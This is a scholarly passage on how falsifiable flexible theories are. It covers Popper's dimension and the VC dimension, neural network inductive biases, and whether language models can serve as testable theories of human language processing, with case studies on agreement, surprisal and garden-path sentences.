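Vanpaemel's remedy requires two sets of probabilities, both written down before anyone looks at the new data. The first, the prior predictive, is the theory's prediction averaged over its adjustable numbers, with each value weighted by its probability under the theory. (The 0.1 for model C was a prior predictive.) The second, the data prior, is how plausible each outcome is, based on things like earlier experiments. The test is strong if some plausible outcomes fall outside the range that contains nearly all of the theory's probability, which Vanpaemel set at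 99.99% in a worked example.

The curve that fitted the invented results on memory for digits cannot fall and then rise again, whatever values its two numbers take. It therefore rules out people failing with lists of six digits and succeeding with lists of eight, but this counts for little because nobody who has tried the task expects that result. The claim that memory holds a fixed number of items is riskier, because it rules out people remembering fewer long words than short ones, which a psychologist might well expect.

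van Dongen and colleagues accept most of this but complain that Vanpaemel does not say how many plausible outcomes a theory has to exclude. They also object that an outcome outside the theory's range does not count against it until we compare it with a rival. The second complaint seems the more serious. If a coin is fair, every sequence of twenty tosses is as improbable as twenty heads, yet nobody gives up the belief that it is fair unless another hypothesis predicted the sequence better.

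### Counting points: two measures of dimension

Another way to measure a theory's flexibility is to find the fewest observations that could contradict it. Popper proposed a measure of this kind, called "dimension", for comparing two theories when neither one's set of potential falsifiers contains the other's. A theory has dimension d if no set of d observations can contradict it but some set of d + 1 can.

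Suppose the theory is that two quantities, x and y, lie on a straight line, and each observation is a point with a different value of x. A line can pass through any two such points, so two observations never refute the theory. Three can, so its dimension is 2. If the theory is instead that the points lie on a parabola, y = ax² + bx + c, three observations never refute it, because some curve of this form passes through any three points (counting a straight line as a parabola with a = 0). Four can, so its dimension is 3. Popper concluded that the straight-line theory is easier to falsify and therefore simpler. He also noticed that the dimension matched the number of adjustable quantities in each formula, two for the line and three for the parabola, and took that number to indicate how testable a theory is.

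The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension looks very similar. It comes from statistical learning theory, the mathematics of when a rule learned from examples will work on new ones. It applies to a class of rules that sort things into two groups, such as all the straight lines that divide a sheet of paper into a plus side and a minus side. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way.

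Three points that form a triangle can be labelled plus or minus in 2³ = 8 ways, and in each case some straight line separates the pluses from the minuses. No set of four points has this property. If the points are the corners of a square, for instance, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. The VC dimension of straight-line rules on a plane is therefore 3.

Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009) compare the two measures in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory*. They put Popper's dimension at 2 for the same straight-line rules, because his definition needs only one set of three points that can contradict every rule, and no line can separate three points in a row labelled plus, minus, plus. The VC dimension is 3, because it is the size of the largest set that the rules can separate however its points are labelled, and three points in a triangle form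 such a set. The gap grows when each case has more measurements. With height, weight and waist size, for example, the rules are flat planes in a three-dimensional space, and their VC dimension is 4, but Popper's dimension is still 2.

Popper seems to have missed how much a theory's dimension can depend on the way the observed points are arranged. He gave the theory that planets move in ellipses a dimension of five. But no ellipse passes through three points in a straight line, so three exact observations could refute the theory, and its dimension should be two.

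Corfield and colleagues suggest that the two measures suit different jobs. Popper's suits a scientist who actively looks for counterexamples. If someone claims that a flat plane separates the measurements of men from those of women, this scientist can refute the claim by finding a woman, a man and another woman whose measurements lie along a line in that order. The VC dimension suits someone who receives examples passively and wants to know how far to trust a rule that has worked so far. A guarantee of the form "with probability x, this rule will be right on at least a share y of new cases from the same source" is available if the dimension is finite, but not if it is infinite.

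The measures can disagree about how widening a theory's range affects its falsifiability. Popper counted a claim about all heavenly bodies as more falsifiable than the same claim about planets, because there are more places to look for a counterexample. But a wider range can never lower the VC dimension and may raise it, which makes the theory less falsifiable by that measure. The VC dimension rises if the added cases let the rules label a larger set of points in every way.

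The VC dimension also shows what is wrong with counting adjustable numbers. One family of rules labels a point x plus if sin(bx) is positive and minus if it is negative. Its only adjustable number, b, sets how fast the wave oscillates. Eight choices of b label three points as follows.

| b ÷ π | x = 0.1 | x = 0.01 | x = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + |
| 11 | − | + | + |
| 101 | + | − | + |
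| 111 | − | − | + |
| 1001 | + | + | − |
| 1011 | − | + | − |
| 1101 | + | − | − |
| 1111 | − | − | − |

These are all eight labellings. The digits of b work as a code, in which each 1 before the final digit turns one of the points into a minus. A fourth point at 0.0001 needs only one more digit, and we can keep adding points this way for ever. Sine waves, which Popper had called simple, therefore have an infinite VC dimension. One number can store any amount of data if we can write it with unlimited precision. Other classes of rules have a very large number of parameters but a low VC dimension. So the 70 billion weights of Centaur, a language model trained to predict human choices, do not by themselves show how much it could have fitted.

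### What neural networks can fit

Critics who say that a neural network can fit anything often have in mind the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko proved a version of it in 1989, and Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved another the same year. They proved that a network with a single hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between the input and the output, can match any continuous function across the whole of a limited range of inputs, to within any margin of error, if the layer has enough units.

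The theorem shows only that a suitable network exists. The number of units may have to grow as the margin shrinks, so the theorem doesn't imply that a single network of fixed size can match everything. It also doesn't imply that training would find the right weights, or that a network trained on some examples would be right about others. Polynomials have the same power if their degree can be as high as we like, but a polynomial of fixed degree, such as a straight line, still rules out many outcomes.

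In a more damaging result from psychology, Dominic Massaro reported in 1988 that one kind of network with a hidden layer could reproduce the results of several rival psychological processes, at most one of which could be the process people use. So if such a network fits the results from real people, we cannot tell from the fit which process produced them. Massaro had trained the network on each set of results, so it was like model C after tuning. His finding does not show that the network would have learned every set equally easily or predicted new cases equally well for all of them.

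Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that much larger networks have this flexibility too. They took networks that had learned to recognise objects in photographs and did well on new photographs. They then trained networks of the same design on photographs with random labels, so a frog might be labelled "truck". These networks also learned their labels with essentially no errors. Because the labels followed no pattern, the networks could only have memorised each one, and they could do no better than guess on new photographs.

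The VC dimension of such networks is enormous, which is usually taken to predict that they will overfit, matching accidents in their training data and then failing on new cases. With real labels, they mostly do not fail. Buchholz and Raidl (2022), in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, conclude that the VC dimension is not a meaningful guide to neural networks, because it describes all the rules that a design could express with some setting of its weights and ignores how training picks one of them. Popper, however, was interested in the simplicity of a single hypothesis.

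### Limits that are preferences

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that a neural network can strongly prefer some solutions even if, as the random-label experiment seems to show, it rules none out. Wilson distinguishes a hard limit, which makes some solutions impossible, from a soft preference, which lets a learner reach less preferred solutions only if the data require it.

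Polynomials again give a simple example. A polynomial of degree 15 can bend up to fourteen times, and if we fit it to a few points near a straight line, it will often swing wildly between them. One cure is a hard limit, such as allowing nothing above degree 2. Wilson's alternative is to keep all the terms but charge for them, by choosing the coefficients w that minimise

misfit to the data + Σⱼ γʲwⱼ², with γ greater than 1.

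Here wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. If γ is 2, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty when it is on x and 1,024 when it is on x¹⁰. The curve therefore bends only when bending improves the fit enough to outweigh the added penalty. Wilson compared this polynomial with ordinary polynomials of degree 2 and degree 15, on three problems of different complexity and with training sets of different sizes. The penalized polynomial did as well as the others or better every time. A degree-150 polynomial with a similar penalty described simple data sensibly and could also fit pure noise exactly, so this flexibility is not unique to neural networks.

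A theorem that is much older than today's networks makes the point precise. Before seeing any data, give every possible rule h a probability P(h), with a total of no more than 1. Then with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where n is the number of training cases, both errors are shares between 0 and 1, and the new cases come from the same source. The number of rules appears nowhere in the formula. What matters is how much probability the chosen rule had in advance.

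Suppose that each extra bit needed to write a rule down halves its probability, and that we have 50,000 photographs of ten kinds of object. With δ at 0.05, a 1,000-bit rule will have an error rate on new photographs at most about 8 percentage points above its rate in training. A rule that simply stores 50,000 random labels needs about 166,000 bits. The square root is then more than 1, and since no error rate can exceed 1, the theorem guarantees nothing. So the same network, with the same ability to fit anything, gets a useful guarantee in one case and none in the other, which is what the random-label experiment would lead us to want. Real networks can also get useful guarantees. Wilson reports a calculation showing, with at least 95% probability, that a network with millions of weights would misclassify at most 16.6% of new images from a standard collection.

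Researchers disagree about why neural networks prefer simple solutions. Buchholz and Raidl credit the training procedure, which in some cases provably tends towards solutions with small weights without being explicitly designed to. Wilson doubts that the training procedure is essential, citing an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a setting that fit the training data. The resulting networks did about as well on new cases as normally trained ones. Wilson attributes this to simple solutions taking up much more of the space of possible weights than complicated ones, so that even a random search is likely to find one.

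A soft preference can be almost as effective as a hard limit. The properties of a molecule do not change when it rotates, and engineers can build a network whose predictions cannot change with rotation either. Wilson describes networks that were biased towards this symmetry but not restricted to it. After training on a small amount of data, they followed the symmetry almost perfectly and predicted as well as the restricted networks. Where the symmetry in the data was only approximate, they predicted much better than the restricted networks.

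This answers the charge that a flexible network can have no content. A preference gives some results a low probability, as theory A did with eight of the ten digits, and those results count against it when they occur. Somebody still has to state the preference precisely, and for a theory of the mind it also has to resemble people's preferences. A bias towards rules that take few bits to write down might help a network recognise trucks even if children don't generalise that way.

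Many rules fit the training cases equally well, and a learner's preference among them determines which one it learns. Researchers usually test this preference with held-out data. Good scores on held-out cases show that the network did more than store its training data and that its preference suits the source of the data, but they don't show what the preference is. For example, a network trained on attempts to recall lists of digits could have learned to use either the number of items or the time they take to say, and testing it on more digit lists would hardly help to tell which.

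The test also works only if nobody has used the held-out data to choose the model. A researcher who trains forty networks, scores them all on the same held-out answers and reports only the best has in effect fitted a parameter with forty possible values to those answers.

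## Which part of a language model would be the theory

Whether a language model rules out any outcomes depends on which part of it we treat as the theory. Subject–verb agreement is a convenient test. English speakers say "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", matching the plural verb to "keys", the main noun of the subject, and not to the closer noun "cabinet". So they must be relying on the sentence's structure and not only on which words are next to each other.

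Here are four candidates for the theory, each with a result about agreement that would count against it.

| Candidate | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| One trained network with fixed weights, as a description of what a speaker knows | Speakers reject the verb that the network makes more probable (but only once someone adds a linking hypothesis) |
| A network's design, learning rule and training data, as an account of learning | People with the same experience learn a different rule |
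| The claim that some network of this kind matches people | Nothing |
| The claim that people share one named property with a network | People make errors where the property would prevent them |

In *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing*, Baroni (2021) proposed treating networks as linguistic theories at two levels. An untrained network of a particular design is a general theory of language, because it defines which grammars a learner could end up with. The same network after training on English is a grammar of English, because it predicts whether a speaker would accept a given sentence.

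### A trained network as a description of what a speaker knows

Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" a network gives "are" a probability of 0.06 and "is" 0.02. It also gives a probability to every other possible next token, and therefore to every possible sentence. Few theories in linguistics are so specific. But these probabilities describe text, and they imply nothing about people without a linking hypothesis.

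The same probabilities lead to different predictions about speakers under different links. One link is that speakers accept the more probable verb and reject the other. The network would then be wrong about English speakers if most of them preferred "is". Another link is that speakers who complete the sentence aloud choose each verb in proportion to its probability. The network then predicts that they say "is" in 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.06), or 25%, of their completions. If speakers accept only "are" but mistakenly say "is" in 2% of completions, the network's prediction is correct under the first link but much too high under the second.

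Baroni and colleagues ran a test of the first kind in 2018. They used LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and updates a running summary as it goes. After training on Wikipedia in English, Hebrew, Italian or Russian, the networks usually gave the correct form a higher probability than the incorrect one. They did so even in nonsense sentences, such as one about a carrot around some lions, where they could not have relied on familiar phrases. In Italian, the network did only slightly worse than native speakers.

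Baroni also cites evidence that in some kinds of sentence, LSTMs make the verb agree with the first noun even when that noun isn't the subject. If speakers don't do this, those networks are false as descriptions of what speakers know. Before training, the networks could have developed different behavior, but that doesn't make them any more accurate now that their weights are fixed.

It is less clear whose knowledge a trained network would describe. Shah and Varma point out that networks learn from the pooled text of many people, so they may not reflect how individuals differ. Baroni's proposal avoids this problem because it is about an idealised speaker of the language, but that makes the network harder to test against any one person.

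### A design and its training as a theory of learning

A trained network describes, at best, what someone knows after learning a language. An account of how they learn it has to include the network's design, its learning rule and its training data. The untrained design, which Baroni says defines a space of possible grammars, forbids very little on its own, because large networks can memorise even random labels. It forbids much more when we combine it with a learning rule and a particular set of data, because the network will then reliably learn some of the rules that fit the data and not others, a tendency called its inductive bias.

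Baroni describes an experiment by Eugene Kharitonov and Rahma Chaabouni, who trained networks on only four examples: aabaa → b, bbabb → a, aaaaa → a and bbbbb → b. "Copy the middle letter" and "copy the third letter" both fit all four, but they give different answers for aaabaaa, where the middle letter is b and the third is a. Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, had a strong bias towards the middle letter. So did LSTMs with attention, an added mechanism for looking back at earlier items. LSTMs without attention and convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring items, had a strong bias towards the third letter.

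A child learning agreement could face a similar choice. "The keys are here" fits both the rule "agree with the subject" and the rule "agree with the nearest noun". Suppose that models of a certain design, trained only on short sentences like this, nearly always produce "The keys to the cabinet is". If children with the same experience say "are", they do not learn the way these models do.

The condition "with the same experience" is hard to meet. The training data stands in for what a child hears, and text from the internet is a poor substitute in both amount and kind. If the model behaves differently from people, the design might therefore be wrong, or only the choice of data. Researchers can separate these two explanations by training several designs on the same data, as Kharitonov and Chaabouni did.

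### The claim that some network matches people

A network may give "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Its supporters can then train a larger network, or change the design, until one favours "are". If they claim only that some network of this kind matches people, the earlier failures don't refute them. Their claim is unfalsifiable in the same way as the claim that life exists somewhere beyond the Earth.

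The universal approximation theorem implies that if English speakers had all said "The keys to the cabinet is", some network would have matched that too. On this reading, the critics are right that language models rule nothing out.

Ong sees the same problem in interpreting a network's failures. If a network can do something, its design and data are sufficient for that ability. But if it fails, we can't infer that it lacks something necessary, because a newer model may later succeed.

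Researchers can slip into this loose claim without stating it. Baroni looked at one specialist workshop's papers on the grammatical abilities of neural networks. In 2018, 12 of the 13 papers studied LSTMs. In 2020, all nine studied transformers, and none gave a linguistic reason for choosing them. A few cited earlier results from LSTMs as support, although the two designs are very different. Baroni thinks researchers had mostly adopted whichever design worked best in applications. That is sensible in engineering, but anyone who had proposed LSTMs as a theory of language would have needed to explain why they dropped them.

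### A named property that people share with the network

The last candidate treats the network as a source of hypotheses. Someone finds a property inside it, states the property in words, and claims that people have it too. Baroni describes an example from work led by Yair Lakretz, who examined LSTMs cell by cell to see how they handle subject-verb agreement. A small group of cells stored whether the subject was singular or plural until the verb arrived, but it could store only one such value at a time. When those cells were already in use, a more diffuse system that relied on nearby words handled agreement.

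This implies that in sentences with one long agreement inside another, such as "The kid that the dogs near the toy like is tired", the network should make more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, although the inner verb is much closer to its subject. The cells store "singular" at "kid", so they cannot also store "plural" at "dogs". At the inner verb, the network therefore relies on the backup system, which wrongly favours "likes" because the nearest noun, "toy", is singular. At the outer verb, the cells release the stored value and correctly favour "is".

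Lakretz and colleagues tested LSTMs and people and found the asymmetry in both, though it was weaker in people. This is better evidence than another high score on "The keys to the cabinet", because almost any account of English grammar implies that people get that sentence right. In this test, people might well have found the longer connection harder, which would have contradicted the claim.

The claim also doesn't depend on the network's success as a product. The study took about four years, and by its end many engineers considered LSTMs obsolete, but that doesn't affect whether people store one value at a time. If they don't, the claim is false, and building a larger network won't change that. However, other mechanisms might produce the same errors, so one successful prediction cannot establish that people use this one.

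### From probabilities to reading times

Surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, links a word's probability to the effort of reading it. The surprisal of a word w is

surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w | the words before it).

Surprisal is measured in bits, and it rises by one bit each time the probability halves. If "names" has a probability of 0.2 after "She wrote down the list of", its surprisal is about 2.3 bits. If "digits" has a probability of 0.03, its surprisal is about 5.1 bits.

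To get from bits to milliseconds, researchers fit a formula such as

reading time = a + b × surprisal + effects of the word's length, frequency and position,

where a is a baseline and b is the time that each extra bit costs. For GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, b is roughly 2 milliseconds. "Digits" should therefore take about 5.5 milliseconds longer than "names", apart from the other effects.

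In its strong form, surprisal theory holds that everything that makes a word hard to process does so by making it less predictable. This forbids a grammatical construction from slowing readers more than the surprisal of its words implies. The weaker form is only that less predictable words take longer to read. Studies of ordinary text have generally supported this link, and researchers have found it in many languages.

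### Sentences that slow readers far more than surprisal predicts

Many readers stumble at "remained" in "The girl fed the lamb remained calm". They have assumed that the girl was feeding the lamb, but the sentence is grammatical only if someone fed the lamb to the girl. Psychologists call this a garden-path sentence because it misleads readers at first. "The girl who was fed the lamb remained calm" is unambiguous, so the difference between the two sentences in reading time from "remained" onwards measures how much the mistake slows readers down.

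Marten van Schijndel and Tal Linzen used ordinary sentences to estimate how much each bit of surprisal slows reading, then used that estimate to predict the slowdowns in three kinds of garden-path sentence. *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (2022) recounts that the predicted slowdowns were much too small for all three. The predictions also got the differences between the three kinds wrong, which suggests that no single estimate of the slowdown per bit would have worked.

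Huang and colleagues collected reading times from 2,000 people in a 2024 study, in which participants pressed a key to reveal each word. In sentences like the one about the lamb, "remained" and the two words after it took over 300 milliseconds longer than in the unambiguous version. GPT-2's surprisal for these words was about 4 bits higher. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, give the simple calculation:

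4 bits × 2 ms per bit = 8 ms.

That is nearly 40 times too small. To reach 300 milliseconds at this rate, the ambiguity would have to add 150 bits, making the three words 2¹⁵⁰ times less probable.

The result counts against three claims taken together (the Duhem–Quine problem again): that GPT-2's probabilities match readers' expectations, that reading time rises in proportion to surprisal, and that each bit of surprisal adds the same amount of time in all sentences. Someone who wants to keep the link between surprisal and reading time can reject the first claim. The network may keep several interpretations of a sentence open at once, while people commit to one. "Remained" would then be nearly impossible for a reader who had settled on the wrong interpretation, but not for the network.

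Timkey and colleagues tested this with networks that build explicit grammatical analyses of a sentence. They set limits from 1 to 1,000 on the number of analyses a network could keep. The predicted slowdown was usually largest with limits between 2 and 10, but it was still far too small, even when they kept only analyses that fitted the wrong interpretation. Higher limits also gave better predictions for ordinary sentences, so one fixed limit would not suit both. Blaming the network in this way was a legitimate rescue because it led to a new prediction, but that prediction failed.

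Another possible rescue, which Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026) point out in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, is that reading time might rise faster than in proportion to surprisal. The slowdown per bit estimated from easy sentences would then be too low for hard ones. This could explain part of the shortfall, but it does not obviously explain why surprisal gets the order of difficulty wrong. Sentences like the one about the lamb slow people down the most of the three kinds, but surprisal predicts that they will be about as easy as the easiest kind.

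Timkey and colleagues mention a separate study that found the same shortfall in networks with many different designs and training texts, which makes it harder to attribute to any one network. That study also tracked readers' eye movements. Surprisal accounted for the slowdown when readers carried on through the sentence, but it greatly underestimated how often they went back to reread. Readers probably have a second process for repairing a wrong interpretation, and a word's probability doesn't measure how much effort that repair takes. Together, these results are strong evidence against the strong form of the link, but they don't rule out the weaker form.

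Zhou and colleagues replaced surprisal with a measure of how much a new word changes the probabilities of the sentence's possible grammatical structures:

D( P(structures | words so far, including w) ‖ P(structures | words before w) ).

D is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same, and grows as they differ more. "The dog chased the table" ends with a more surprising word than "The dog chased the cat", but both words leave the structure much the same. "Remained" changes it a lot. Unlike surprisal, this measure ranked the three kinds of garden-path sentence correctly, but it still underestimated the slowdowns. It was also no better than its rivals at predicting which sentences of a given kind would be hardest.

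This new link was somewhat adjustable. D has a setting that determines how much the most probable structures count, and the match improved as Zhou and colleagues raised it. They also report that another standard way of representing grammatical structure often gave the wrong pattern. The correct order would be more impressive if it held for new kinds of garden-path sentence without changing these choices.

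### Larger models that predict reading times worse

Early studies found that language models with lower perplexity predicted reading times better. Oh and Schuler (*Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, 2022) found the reverse in 17 models from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion weights. They used reading times from 181 people who read stories by pressing a key for each word, and from 10 people whose eyes were tracked as they read newspaper editorials. In every family, predictions got worse with each increase in model size.

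The larger models underestimated reading times most at nouns and adjectives, especially names. Oh and Schuler suggest that these models had learned from far more text than any person reads, and so could predict words that surprise people. For example, a model trained on hundreds of articles about a minor politician might easily predict that politician's surname. Their later paper, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), supports this explanation. It found that most models of current sizes predicted reading times best after training on about two billion tokens, a thousandth of what Llama 2 was trained on, and then got worse.

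Recent work has extended the finding. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) rules out the explanation that the test texts were in the models' training data. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports the same trend for brain scans. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that the best predictions of reading time come from models that behave like n-gram models, which use only the last few words. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), a study of reading in Chinese, notes that the effect of model size should differ between collections of text if the relation between surprisal and reading effort depends on genre.

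Unlike the garden-path results, this failure counts mainly against the networks. It refutes the idea that the better a network predicts text, the closer its probabilities are to a reader's expectations. The link between surprisal and reading time can still hold, because readers may slow down in proportion to their own surprisal, which a smaller network estimates better. The concentration of errors on names fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

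Keeping the link in this way causes a problem if researchers then look for whichever network fits best. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, complain that studies now compute surprisal from dozens or even hundreds of networks and treat them as interchangeable. Researchers can then end up testing only the loose claim that some network matches people. It would be safer to choose a network in advance, such as one trained on two billion tokens, and use it to predict new reading times.

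Buxó-Lugo and colleagues also show that a good fit reveals little about a network's internal steps. They compared GPT-2 with a Pythia model of similar size. The two models' final probabilities for people's own sentence completions had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They then converted the numbers in the models' earlier layers into guesses at the next word. Pythia's early guesses were mostly strings of symbols, while GPT-2's were mostly real words throughout. If surprisal from both models fits reading times about equally well, researchers cannot tell from the fit which model's steps are more like a reader's.

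In May 2025, the maintainers of the story-reading data that Oh and Schuler had used in 2022 announced that the original release had matched each reading time to a word one position off. Oh and Schuler's finding doesn't depend on these data alone, since the eye-tracking data gave the same result. But Buxó-Lugo and colleagues ask why surprisal had seemed to predict reading times so well when they were matched to the wrong words. Part of the answer may be that a difficult word often slows readers on the next words too. Even so, the success was weaker evidence than it looked, because the tests had not revealed the mismatch.

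### Shah and Varma's criteria

Surprisal is only one possible link. Shah and Varma describe another for the task of judging which of two numbers is larger. A network represents each number as a list of values, and the link is that people take longer when the two lists are more alike. A third option is to give the network the same written question as a participant and compare their answers. This needs the least translation, but small changes in wording can change the answers greatly.

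Shah and Varma propose seven criteria for using a pretrained language model (one already trained on general text) as an account of cognition. Researchers should test each phenomenon with several experiments, and use several methods to find out why the model succeeds or fails. They should check whether its abilities improve during training as children's do with age. They should compare models with different fine-tuning, in case the fine-tuning produced the match with human behavior. They should document the linking hypothesis and study it in its own right, and check whether performance on different tasks is correlated in models as it is in people. The last criterion, which Shah and Varma call speculative, is that training should include senses such as vision and touch, and interaction with the world.

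They also suggest two ways to build better models. One is to train them on material like what children encounter, in a similar order. The other is to fine-tune a model on a few basic cognitive tasks and then test it on many others.

The call for several experiments makes sense, because surprisal would look like a much more complete explanation if nobody had tested it on garden-path sentences. But none of the criteria requires researchers to name in advance a result that would make them give up the model. Shah and Varma also want evidence that the link fits well for each task. This could make the model harder to refute, because a researcher who can pick a new link for every task has one more thing to adjust. In the garden-path studies, researchers avoided this problem by fixing the link and the extra reading time per bit of surprisal on ordinary sentences, then applying both to sentences where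 they could fail.

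## The dispute over language models as theories of language

Since the 1950s, Noam Chomsky and the linguists who follow him have tried to describe what speakers know about their language as a system of explicit rules or principles. This approach is called generative grammar. Chomsky argues that children hear too little language to work out such a system unless they are born with part of it, which he calls universal grammar. In March 2023, Piantadosi posted a paper online claiming that language models had refuted the whole approach, and in 2024 he published it with replies to critics.

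### Piantadosi's argument

Piantadosi begins by pointing out that language models are programs that run. A theory written as a program has to be complete and consistent enough to produce predictions, and he says most of generative linguistics has never met that standard.

The models also predict a very wide range of linguistic behaviour. When Piantadosi asked how an ant could sink an aircraft carrier, ChatGPT wrote a coherent story in grammatical sentences, and a Google search found no match for its opening. SyntaxGym, a standard set of tests, covers constructions that linguists have studied closely, such as agreement and nested clauses. A version of GPT-2 had the best score at the time, nearly 90%.

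Chomsky long used sentences like "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain" to argue that children must already know that grammatical rules depend on structure and not on word order alone. To turn this sentence into a question, a speaker moves the second "is" to the front. Moving the first would give the ungrammatical "Is the accordion that being repaired is out in the rain?" ChatGPT formed the question correctly, although nobody had built the grammar into it. It had learned mainly by predicting text, with some later fine-tuning based on human feedback.

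Finally, Piantadosi argues that no rival theory does as much as language models do. Generative linguists had apparently never run their own grammars on SyntaxGym, so they had no score to compare with the models' scores.

These premises don't yet show that language models are the best theories of language. That takes another one, which *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* attributes to some of the models' supporters: whatever predicts linguistic behaviour best is the best theory. Kodner, Payne and Heinz, in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, reject it because they think a theory must explain as well as predict. Piantadosi defends a version of it with an analogy. A physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens in proportion to distance, r, or to its square could write

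F = α × (1/r) + (1 − α) × (1/r²)

and see which value of α fits the measurements best. If α comes out near 0, the second law is right. Fitting a number has then decided between two theories, and Piantadosi holds that training a network does the same with billions of numbers and a vast space of possible theories.

The analogy leaves out how much the physicist knew beforehand. Both laws were already in the formula, so α = 0 clearly means that doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter rather than a half. Piantadosi agrees that reading a network's weights in this way would take much more work, but insists that "the theory is certainly in there".

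Collins (2024) doubts that language models are theories at all, because they belong to a class of methods that can approximate any mathematical function. Collins compares them to Fourier series, which match a curve by adding up waves. Enough waves could describe a planet's path, but the list of their sizes would not contain the law of gravity. Piantadosi answers a similar complaint from Chomsky by arguing that a trained network carries out one specific computation, and that designs able to fit equally many patterns still differ in how well they learn language. Both points are correct, but they defend a particular network, or a particular design and training text, rather than the general idea that a neural network can be a theory of language.

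### Who can laugh whom

Ambridge and Blything defend a narrower claim about the puzzle of how English speakers learn which verbs can directly express causing an action. "The ball rolled" can become "Someone rolled the ball", but "The man laughed" can't become "Someone laughed the man". We have to say "Someone made the man laugh" instead.

For a set of verbs, Ambridge and Blything asked text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, to rate both forms on a five-point scale. They compared its ratings with those of 48 students at the University of Liverpool. Subtracting one form's rating from the other's shows how strongly a rater prefers "made" for each verb, and removes the effect of any general dislike of rare words. The model's preferences correlated with the students' at 0.92.

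Traditional grammars record only whether a verb can take an object, but people find sentences acceptable to different degrees. A rival account by the linguist Adele Goldberg does predict degrees. The more often people hear "made the man laugh" where they might have heard "laughed the man", the worse the second should sound. But to calculate a number from this account, a researcher has to choose a formula and decide which sentences count, such as whether "She dropped her guard" uses the verb in the same way as "She dropped the ball". Researchers don't have to make these decisions with the language model. This is the best part of Ambridge and Blything's case, because each decision gives researchers a chance to adjust the prediction to the data.

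Their second test is weaker. They gave a model three invented verbs, meaning to laugh, fall or disappear in a particular way, and each time it favoured the form with "made" by about 75 to 25. But all three meanings call for the same answer, so a model that always favoured "made" would have passed too. An invented verb meaning to roll in a particular way would have been a better check.

OpenAI had also withdrawn text-davinci-002 by then, so Ambridge and Blything used a different model. They write that "the model is the theory". If so, they tested one theory on familiar verbs and another on invented ones, and outside researchers can no longer test the first. They suggest in a footnote that models' judgements may soon become the standard against which human ratings are checked for error. The theory could not then fail, because any human rating that disagreed with it would be counted as a mistake.

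Some critics object that nobody knows what the model is doing. Ambridge and Blything reply that its code specifies every detail. Müller answers that this confuses the code with the trained network. Engineers know what the code does, but the network's behavior also depends on its training text, which is more than anyone could trace. He compares training to letting water run over soil in a laboratory until it carves valleys, which produces realistic rivers but not a theory of how rivers form.

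Müller is right about the network. The code and the training text together are a better candidate for a theory, because they imply that a learner of this kind, given this text, will come to reject "Someone laughed the man". Ambridge and Blything also point out that the engineers could have chosen a different design, which might have matched people less well. But the engineers weren't trying to describe children, so somebody would still have to claim that children learn the way the code specifies. That claim is already doubtful, because the models were trained on thousands of times more words than a child hears.

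### What speakers know and the mistakes they make

*Why large language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition* (Katzir, 2023) gives the most detailed list of objections. One concerns the distinction between competence, what a speaker knows about a language, and performance, what the speaker manages to do on a given occasion. "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" is grammatical and means that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse, and the mouse died. Most people misunderstand it at first, but many can work it out with more time, so their difficulty seems to lie in working memory rather than in their knowledge of English. ChatGPT also got the sentence wrong, but Katzir argues that more time did not help it because the mistake was part of what it had learned.

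Müller points out that established schools of linguistics would fail the same test. Usage-based construction grammar, for example, rejects the distinction between competence and performance. But this point only answers people who say that language models are not theories. A more promising reply is to treat the network as an account of competence and add a separate account of performance, such as a limit on memory. Chatbots released since 2023 can also write out intermediate steps before answering, which gives them something like extra time.

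Neither reply is enough unless the combined account predicts where people stumble and when they recover. Attempts to predict how much garden-path sentences slow readers down show how hard that is. Katzir (2026), in *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation*, says there is no evidence that language models have difficulty with nested sentences. This is nearly the opposite of the complaint in 2023, but both would count against the models, because people first struggle with such sentences and then succeed. The objection applies to any trained network offered as a complete account of a speaker. It makes the network a poor theory, because the network gets people's behaviour wrong.

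### Likely sentences and correct ones

Katzir also objects that language models only output probabilities, while people can distinguish how likely a sentence is from whether it is correct. These examples come from the 2026 lecture.

| Sentence | Is it likely? | Is it correct? |
|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinets were missing | Yes | No |
| The lettuce the cabbage saw absconded | No | Yes |
| Kim danced | Yes | Yes |
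| The a dog saw | No | No |

In 2023 Katzir asked ChatGPT to choose between two continuations of a sentence. It picked the common but ungrammatical "are" over the grammatical but unlikely "destroys".

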